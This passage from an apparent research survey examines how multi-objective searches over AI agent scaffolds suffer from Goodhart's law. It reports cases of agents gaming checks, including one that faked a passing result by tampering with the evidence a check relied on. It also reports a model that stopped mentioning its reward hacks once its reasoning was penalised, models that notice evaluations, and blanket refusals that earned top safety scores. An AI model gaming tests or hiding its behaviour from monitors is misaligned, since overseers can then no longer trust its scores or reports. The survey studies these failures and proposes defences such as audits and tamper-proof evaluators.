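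That measure would be easy to apply to agents, because a search already records which tasks each agent solves. If one agent solves tasks 1 to 30 of 60 and another solves tasks 16 to 45, both score 50%, but their results differ on 30 tasks. A search that selects on task score ranks them equally, while one with a diversity objective would keep both if the rest of the population resembled neither.

Unreliable agents could score well on this objective without doing anything new. An agent that solves each of 60 tasks half the time will get different results on about 30 of them when the search runs it again, so it would look as unusual as a truly different design. Averaging several runs before comparing agents would reduce the problem, but it would require several times as many test runs.

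Variety is useful for choosing parents but not for choosing the agent that people will use. An agent that behaves unlike any other may have found a better method or a new way to cause damage, so the final choice has to depend on task score and safety.

### Robots that had to work outside the simulator

Testing robots in a simulator is fast and cheap, but evolution tends to find movements that work only because the simulator gets some physical detail wrong. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) treated this as a conflict between two objectives, performance in simulation and transferability, which is how closely the robot's real behaviour would match its simulated behaviour.

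Measuring transferability directly would have required running every candidate on a real robot, so the researchers tested only a few during the search and compared each one's real behaviour with its simulated behaviour. They used these trials to build a simple model that predicted the mismatch for the other candidates. The method found controllers that performed and transferred well after only about ten trials on the physical robot, both on a navigation task with a small wheeled robot and on a walking task with a four-legged one.

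For a language-model agent, the benchmark corresponds to the simulator, and real users, websites and company databases correspond to the real world. A search could test a few agents under realistic conditions, identify which behaviours go with a large drop in performance from the benchmark, and penalise those behaviours in other candidates. None of the agent searches described so far selects on a predicted drop of this kind.

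Ten trials would give a search much less information about an agent than about a robot. One robot trial is quite informative because it measures how far the robot's path differs from its simulated path. If an agent's trials are only scored pass or fail, ten of them estimate a success rate near 50% with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The method also assumes that similar behaviour in the simulator leads to similar errors outside it. That is reasonable for robots with legs or wheels, but less so for agents, because a small change in wording can alter what an agent does.

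Changing the test conditions during a search is a simpler alternative. Iacob and colleagues had agents write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. In one set of five searches, the robot always learned to walk on clear ground. In another five, the search later put larger and larger obstacles in its way. The researchers then asked the evolved agents for rewards that would teach the robot to jump, which neither set of searches had tested:

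| Search | Average score on jumping | Searches that produced a jumping robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ground only | 0.306 | 3 of 5 |
| Growing obstacles | 0.365 | 5 of 5 |

If the obstacles made no difference, both failures would still fall in the first group about two times in nine, so the result is only suggestive. But because each search was repeated five times, the comparison is more informative than most comparisons of agent searches. The method also needs no new objective.

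### Networks that paid for their connections

The strongest evidence that an extra objective can prepare designs for new conditions comes from *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013). The researchers evolved small neural networks to report whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel retina both showed a target pattern. Mouret and Clune later used the same problem to test MAP-Elites.

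In one set of 50 runs, the search selected networks only on the share of the 256 possible images they classified correctly. In another 50, NSGA-II also selected for low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections, which favored fewer and shorter connections. Because performance mattered more, cost counted in only a random quarter of the comparisons. Every run had 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations.

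The researchers then took 50 networks of each kind that made no mistakes and changed the question. The networks now had to report whether either half showed a target. The researchers also ran the experiment in the opposite direction. These are the medians:

| Measure | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best network | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Modularity | 0.18 | 0.42 |
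| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Modularity measures how strongly a network divides into groups of nodes, with many connections within each group and few between groups. More than half of the networks evolved with a penalty on connections had separate groups for the left and right pixels, while none of those evolved without the penalty did. A random change to one half of such a network leaves the other half working, which makes the network easier to improve.

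All the networks in the adaptation test started out perfect, so a better starting score can't explain the faster adaptation. Perfect networks were also easier to find with the cost. For the first question, Clune and colleagues needed 110 runs to get 50 of them with the cost and 320 without it.

Two controls show that the connection cost itself mattered. When the second objective was a random number, the networks were less accurate and less modular than with a connection cost, so a second objective alone was not enough. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them didn't produce modular networks. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) later found that connection costs also led to networks whose modules were arranged in levels. This structure sped up adaptation even after the researchers accounted for modularity.

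In Clune and colleagues' test, the change of question favoured modular networks about as much as any change could. The new question required the same two pattern detectors and differed only in how to combine their outputs. If the patterns had been entirely new, the networks would have had to rebuild the detectors, and the modular networks' advantage might have been much smaller.

### Whether cheap scaffolds would adapt faster

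An objective that cuts an agent's token use may not bring the same benefit, because connection cost depends on how a network is built, while token use depends on what an agent does when it runs. A scaffold with a separate planner and checker may be easy to change and still use many tokens, because the two parts have to exchange messages. A tangled scaffold can use few tokens. Counting the places where one part of the scaffold's code depends on another would match connection cost more closely.

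Modularity may matter less when a language model makes the changes. Random mutations do the most damage in a tangled network because nothing repairs their side effects, whereas a language model can read the whole scaffold and change several connected parts together. The model probably still makes more mistakes in tangled code, so modularity would still have some benefit.

Scale is another obstacle. Each of Clune and colleagues' runs tested about 25 million networks, whereas most searches over agents test between a dozen and a few hundred candidates. A weak pressure towards simpler designs may take far more generations to show an effect than these searches run. MoMHa included a run without a token term, but the result is too hard to interpret to tell whether pressure to save tokens leads to better scaffolds. It would be useful to evolve agents with and without a penalty on dependencies, move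 both groups to a new task, and count how many generations each needed to recover.

### Costs that fell without selection

An objective for running cost is easier to justify as a way to save money, but even this justification is weaker if costs fall without one, as *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) found in some of its experiments. The agent in that paper edits its own code for ten generations, using records of earlier editing sessions. It sees no benchmark tasks, and each new version replaces the previous one without any selection by score.

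Yang and colleagues ran the search once with DeepSeek models and once with GPT models. Each search had two lineages, one looking for missing abilities and the other for better ways to change course when a plan fails. The table compares the starting agent with the final agent of each lineage:

| Model | Benchmark | Solved at start | Solved after | Cost per task at start | Cost per task after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
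| DeepSeek | SWE-bench Verified | 81.7% | 86.7%, 86.7% | 2.14¢ | 1.69¢, 1.84¢ |
| DeepSeek | SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.3% | 66.7%, 73.3% | 5.21¢ | 3.21¢, 3.32¢ |
| DeepSeek | Terminal-Bench | 65.2% | 73.0%, 71.9% | 3.01¢ | 2.64¢, 2.50¢ |
| GPT | SWE-bench Verified | 75.0% | 77.5%, 75.0% | 0.96¢ | 0.91¢, 0.93¢ |
| GPT | SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.3% | 60.0%, 58.3% | 1.31¢ | 1.35¢, 1.33¢ |
| GPT | Terminal-Bench | 43.8% | 55.1%, 44.9% | 2.12¢ | 2.19¢, 1.99¢ |

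With DeepSeek, the cost per task fell in all six comparisons, by 12% to 38%. With GPT, it fell in three and rose in three, never by more than about 6%. One likely reason is that the DeepSeek agent had more waste to cut. On SWE-bench Verified, it started at 44 model calls per task and ended at 33 or 36, while the GPT agent started at 14.

The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers warned both models that extra passes over a task add substantial cost. They told only DeepSeek to keep planning and review in proportion to the task, and to avoid compulsory repeated passes unless the benefit justified the cost. Costs fell most for DeepSeek, which had the clearer instructions to economize. In Tsui and colleagues' experiments, asking coding agents to limit running costs often failed, but those agents were also trying to raise a benchmark score.

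That difference may explain a lot, because a search that selects on task score rewards any habit that solves a few more tasks, including expensive ones such as making several attempts and picking the best. The winning agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine made several attempts in this way and cost more to run than the starting agent. SelfSearch never rewards this habit, so there is less extra cost for a cost objective to reduce.

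Yang and colleagues also ran two searches that did select on task score, using a ten-task test. With DeepSeek, the resulting agents solved 81.8% and 86.4% of the other SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 87.3% for both SelfSearch agents, which suggests that selecting on such a small test added little. They report what these searches cost, but not the resulting agents' cost per task. The per-task costs would show whether selecting on task score raises costs when the models and starting agent are the same.

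## How selected measurements stop tracking what they stand for

An extra objective helps a search only while its measurement tracks the property people care about, and selecting on a measurement tends to make it track that property less well. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of the law. All four can affect a search on several objectives, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

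### Luck in the highest score

Regressional Goodhart happens because a score reflects more than the property of interest, so picking the highest score also favours those other factors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but ability also depends on other things, so the tallest player is rarely the best.

With agents, the other thing is often luck. Suppose a search has produced 100 agents that all have a true safety of 0.80, and it tests each on 50 prompts. The standard error of one agent's score is

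√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) ≈ 0.057

Any one agent has only a 1.85% chance of handling at least 46 prompts safely. If the agents' luck is independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0185)^100 ≈ 0.85

Doing the same for every possible score gives an average best score of 46.4 out of 50, or about 0.93. The search would show a gain of 13 percentage points even though all the agents are equally safe. With 500 prompts per agent, the average best score would be about 0.84.

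This luck still inflates scores when the search uses several objectives. Suppose the 100 agents also have the same true task score, 0.80, which the search measures on 400 tasks with a standard error of 0.02. If it picks the agent with the highest sum of the two scores, the winner's safety will look about 12 points too high and its task score less than two. Luck inflates the noisiest measurement most, so extra test items help most there. A Pareto front has a similar problem at each end. With five separate safety tests of 50 prompts each, every test would have its own apparent best agent, scoring about 0.93.

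*Embedded Agency* describes this as the form that seems easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. If the agents' true safety varies with a standard deviation of three points, the share of the variation in measured scores that is real is

0.03² / (0.03² + 0.057²) ≈ 0.22

The best estimate for an agent that scores 0.93 is then 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.13 ≈ 0.83. This correction needs no new runs, but it does require an estimate of how much the agents really differ. It also changes how much each objective counts. If true task scores vary by the same three points, about 69% of the variation in measured task scores is real, so a one-point lead in task score should get about three times as much weight as a one-point lead in safety. This is a good reason to measure safety more precisely before relying on a sum of the scores.

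A fresh held-out test gives an unbiased score for the winner. With 50 new prompts, the score would still have a standard error of almost six points, and 500 prompts would bring it below two. This requires a supply of new prompts, because a set is no longer fresh once someone has used it to choose between candidates. If the test measures the wrong thing, new prompts of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

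### Scores outside the familiar range

In extremal Goodhart, a measurement tracks its target among ordinary candidates but not among extreme ones. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) divides it into two cases. In model insufficiency, a factor the designer left out comes to dominate. Among typical scaffolds, for instance, lower token use may mostly mean less waste, but once the waste is gone, further reductions come from cutting the agent's checks on its own work. In regime change, optimisation creates conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds, as when the agent that uses the fewest tokens is one that gives up at once.

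Measurements are especially likely to stop tracking what they stand for in a search that keeps a Pareto front, because the front always includes the highest scorer on each objective. In AgentBreeder, the blanket refusals came from the scaffold with the highest safety score on the front.

Good early results are weak evidence that a measurement will keep tracking what it stands for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes cases from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. In these cases, the proxy reward and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

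Over-optimising a measure can be useless for the true goal or can harm it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes these as the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and proves that which one occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how likely very large measurement errors are.

Measurement errors in agent searches may well have such tails. Suppose most safety scores are off by a few points, but one candidate in 200 happens on a trick that earns a perfect score. The chance that a search includes at least one such candidate is about 5% if it tests ten candidates and over 99% if it tests 1,000. The longer search will almost certainly rank a candidate that uses the trick first, even though the safety test is accurate to within a few points for 99.5% of candidates.

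One remedy is to pair each measure with another that catches the opposite failure, as MoMHa does by measuring both refusal of harmful requests and help with harmless ones. This takes more tests and guards only against failures someone has thought of.

Another remedy is to select less strongly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that propose limiting optimisation power when a reward may be wrong. In an agent search, this could mean running fewer generations or choosing at random among the ten highest scorers out of 100. If the top scorer got there by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, the random choice would select it one time in ten instead of every time.

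Choosing at random from the top ten, rather than taking the top scorer, gives up some real quality. In the example where true safety varies by three points, the top scorer has an average true safety of about 0.835, and a random choice from the top ten averages about 0.824. Losing one point is worthwhile for protection against a rare exploit. The protection is much weaker when candidates inherit from one another, because a successful exploit can spread until all of the top ten use it.

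### Features that accompany quality without causing it

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy and its target are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a model trained to predict quality may learn to reward length. Selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

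The same mistake can affect the choice of objectives. In a search's logs, runs that use few tokens may succeed more often because easy tasks need fewer tokens. Using fewer tokens on a hard task doesn't make the task easier, but a designer who sees the correlation might expect selecting for low token use to raise the success rate too, and so cut back on expensive task tests.

To tell the two apart, the designer could run the same scaffold on the same kinds of tasks with and without a token cap and compare success rates. If runs are independent and the success rate is near 50%, the designer needs about 1,600 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. That is practical for short questions but not for long coding tasks, so most searches will probably have to rely on correlations for some of their objectives.

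Model judges are a likely source of this problem because they may reward warnings and a careful tone along with safe content. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) notes that search engines tuned to a single metric have sometimes done worse on outcomes users care about, such as how long they stay on a page. The paper expects similar trouble for systems tuned to one model judge and recommends using several complementary metrics along with human labels.

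A second judge helps more when its mistakes differ from the first judge's. If two judges each miss 5% of harmful answers independently, only 0.25% get past both. If the second judge instead misses half of the answers that the first one missed, 2.5% get past both, ten times as many. Human labels are a more independent check, but they are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to save them for finalists and for answers the judges disagree on.

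### Candidates that change what the test can see

In adversarial Goodhart, someone or something manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not cover this form because the models it studied were too weak to use such strategies, but it warned that stronger models might.

In Zhang and colleagues' side experiment on faked tool use, one agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine got full marks by interfering with the evidence that the check relied on, without solving the problem.

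Adding a task score to the selection rule would not have caught the cheating agent, because hiding the evidence doesn't make an agent worse at coding. The cheating agent would dominate an honest agent that had the same task score and an imperfect result on the check.

Selection can produce such behaviour without any intent to cheat. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolutionary search that was meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. It instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Random changes led to that shortcut, and a language model that reads test logs and writes its own edits could probably find shortcuts much faster.

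The obvious defence is to prevent candidates from tampering with the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. This part would need to include the records the test uses, since protecting the scoring code does not help if an agent can alter the logs. Fixed logging, however, limits the search to designs that use tools in ways the logger can record.

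People can also review the edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records which agent made each change, so a reviewer can trace a suspicious score to the edit behind it. A person can read 80 edits, but a search with thousands of candidates would need automated reviewers, and it could then select edits that those reviewers wrongly approve.

### What happens to properties that nobody measures

Measuring the chosen objectives better still leaves out everything else that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this with a simple model in which a person values several attributes of the world and a robot optimises a measure that includes only some of them. The attributes depend on the same limited resources, so they can't all rise forever.

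Their example is a recommender system with four attributes. Two are in the measure (ad revenue and the quality of users' engagement) and two are not (the diversity of content and the well-being of the community). Total value is the sum of all four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The table follows this system from an invented starting point at which the unmeasured attributes are high, assuming that none can fall below zero:

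| Each measured attribute | Each unmeasured attribute | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the measured attributes helps at first because they had been neglected. After the third row, each further gain does more harm than good, even though the measured total keeps rising.

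Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this kind of process settles down, every unmeasured attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If any of an unmeasured attribute were left, the robot could still trade some of it for more of a measured one, so the process would not have settled. They also prove a stronger result for attributes that can become very bad: under certain conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete measure eventually pushes the true total below any given level. These conditions are met, for example, when each attribute contributes separately to the total and always uses some resources, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

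These assumptions fit agent searches only in part. A scaffold has limited resources, since a model can read only so much text and the user has a budget. But one edit can improve several properties at once, as fixing a bug in the agent's tools might. A search that stops after a few dozen generations also hasn't optimised anything to its limit. The theory is therefore better for predicting where long-run selection pressure leads than how soon the damage begins. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own search, where benchmarks that leave out safety and robustness could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

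### Whether more objectives close the gap

In the recommender example, the true total ends higher when the measure includes more attributes: 10 with one, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. But any unmeasured attribute still falls to zero, even if it is the only one left out. So whether the third attribute was worth adding to the measure depends on what the fourth is. A small loss of convenience may be acceptable, but a complete loss of privacy isn't, even if the total has risen.

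Pareto dominance also covers only the measured objectives. If scores are exact and people want more of every objective, a candidate that dominates another is better on those objectives whatever weights people give them. A higher weighted sum doesn't guarantee this if the weights are wrong. But suppose one agent beats another by two points on both task score and safety, and also writes customer records to a public log. If no test checks the log, the search will prefer the agent that leaks the records.

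Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy is safe to optimise at all. They call a proxy and a true goal hackable if there are two possible behaviours for which

proxy(first) > proxy(second), but true value(first) < true value(second)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy hackable if it scores one policy above another that has a higher true value. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy score never lowers the true value. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic (true value 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room.

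The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans only the attic, and only half the time, it scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true goal. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true goal. Switching from the kitchen to the attic therefore raises the proxy score while lowering the true score. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or if either the proxy or the true goal gives every policy the same score.

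A useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of behaviours, and a search tests a finite number of candidates. But finding that proxy requires knowing which candidates will appear and the true value of each, and a designer who knew this would not need a proxy.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy ranks a single pair of behaviours wrongly, even a pair that no search would reach. They cite an experiment in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true goal under some reference behaviour is hackable if fully optimising it achieves the true goal less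 well than the reference behaviour does. In an agent search, the starting agent is a natural reference, so the designer can apply the definition by comparing the final agent with the starting one on a measure closer to the true goal.

Designers can also revise the objectives as they learn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly switching the objective to the attributes that matter most at the margin guarantees improvement if the changes between reviews are small and the robot gives up unmeasured attributes only to gain measured ones. In the table, a designer who looked at the whole system after the third row would stop or change the measure. Such reviews require people to inspect the agents every few generations and look beyond the scores.

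Another option is to hold every unmeasured attribute constant, which makes every measured gain real. In the table, however, the starting point already uses all the available resources, so the total would stay at 16 under this rule. The rule is also hard to apply to a property that nobody knows how to measure.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) gives an example of revising the objectives. An AI agent ran experiments to build a hierarchy of clusters, which were scored on coherence. The agent found that it could raise the score just by making the clusters finer, until many at the deeper levels contained only one item. The researchers limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the clusters were usable. In 15 runs totalling over 150 iterations, the agent never met all three usability criteria at once.

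The researchers conclude that the trade-off was structural, so more tuning would not have removed it. That is plausible, but 15 failures don't prove it, because a better agent might still have found a solution. Either way, the added measure was useful because it revealed a conflict that the misleadingly good score had hidden, and people could then decide how to handle it.

### Evidence from training models

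Experiments on model training provide further evidence, but only by analogy, because training changes the model instead of the scaffold. Like evolutionary search, training makes behaviour that scores well more common, whatever the reason for the score.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

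If those features track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start correspond to 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the model's written reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number left out would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on that reasoning would have thought hacking fell by 10% when it rose by 26%.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. A search over scaffolds could have the same problem if it selected for clean-looking reasoning logs, for example by favouring prompts that tell the model to keep its explanations short.

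More varied tests may create a different risk by favouring agents that seek a high score. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains that a reward-seeking model reasons about what would score well and acts on it. Such a model may still behave well. For instance, it may avoid faking a test result because it expects a grader to notice.

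The prediction is based on how often each strategy can earn a reward. If training covers ten equally common kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in at most a tenth of the episodes, while working out what the grader wants can earn one in all of them. By the same logic, a search on many benchmarks might favour a scaffold that starts each task with a step for guessing how it will be graded. People could at least read the scaffold and delete that step, which is much easier than removing a tendency from a trained model.

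The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI that measured how a model's preferences shift towards its grader during reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though it doesn't refute the framework's prediction about varied training.

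Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than expected.

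A model may infer that it could be in a test without changing its behaviour. If this inference raised every candidate's safety score by the same amount, it wouldn't affect their ranking. But scaffolds can change how likely the model is to make it. Adding a step that checks whether a request is genuine might raise safety scores partly by prompting the model to consider that it could be in a test. Selection would then favour a benefit that may be smaller in real use. Tests based on records of real tasks would be harder to recognise, but they raise privacy problems and often lack a known right answer.

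### Keeping some measures for audit only

A designer can also leave some safety measures out of selection and check them only at the end. Candidates then gain nothing by scoring well on these measures, so the search does not directly favour those that score well without being safer. Google applies this principle by not penalising what its models write in their reasoning, which keeps the reasoning useful for monitoring. The refusal test that revealed a safety problem in AFlow's final workflow was also not used in the search.

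Such an audit can be fairly small. Testing the starting and final agents on 500 prompts each takes 1,000 responses. If the starting agent is safe 80% of the time, the audit has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of seven percentage points.

An audit works best when it uses a different kind of check from the tests in the search. For example, more prompts of the same type would miss blanket refusals. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends combining several metrics with qualitative accounts. An audit is a good place for those accounts because a person can read a few dozen complete runs of one finalist but not of every candidate.

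The main drawback is that the search does not select for what the audit measures. If safety is measured only in the audit, the search may produce only unsafe agents, which the audit can reject but not improve. It therefore makes sense to select on some safety measures and reserve others for the audit, even though this leaves fewer tests for each purpose.

One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine takes about two weeks, and a failed audit at the end could waste all of it. The audit would become part of the selection if researchers, tempted to save the run, passed its findings back to the search or worked through the finalists until one passed. The next search would then need a new audit.
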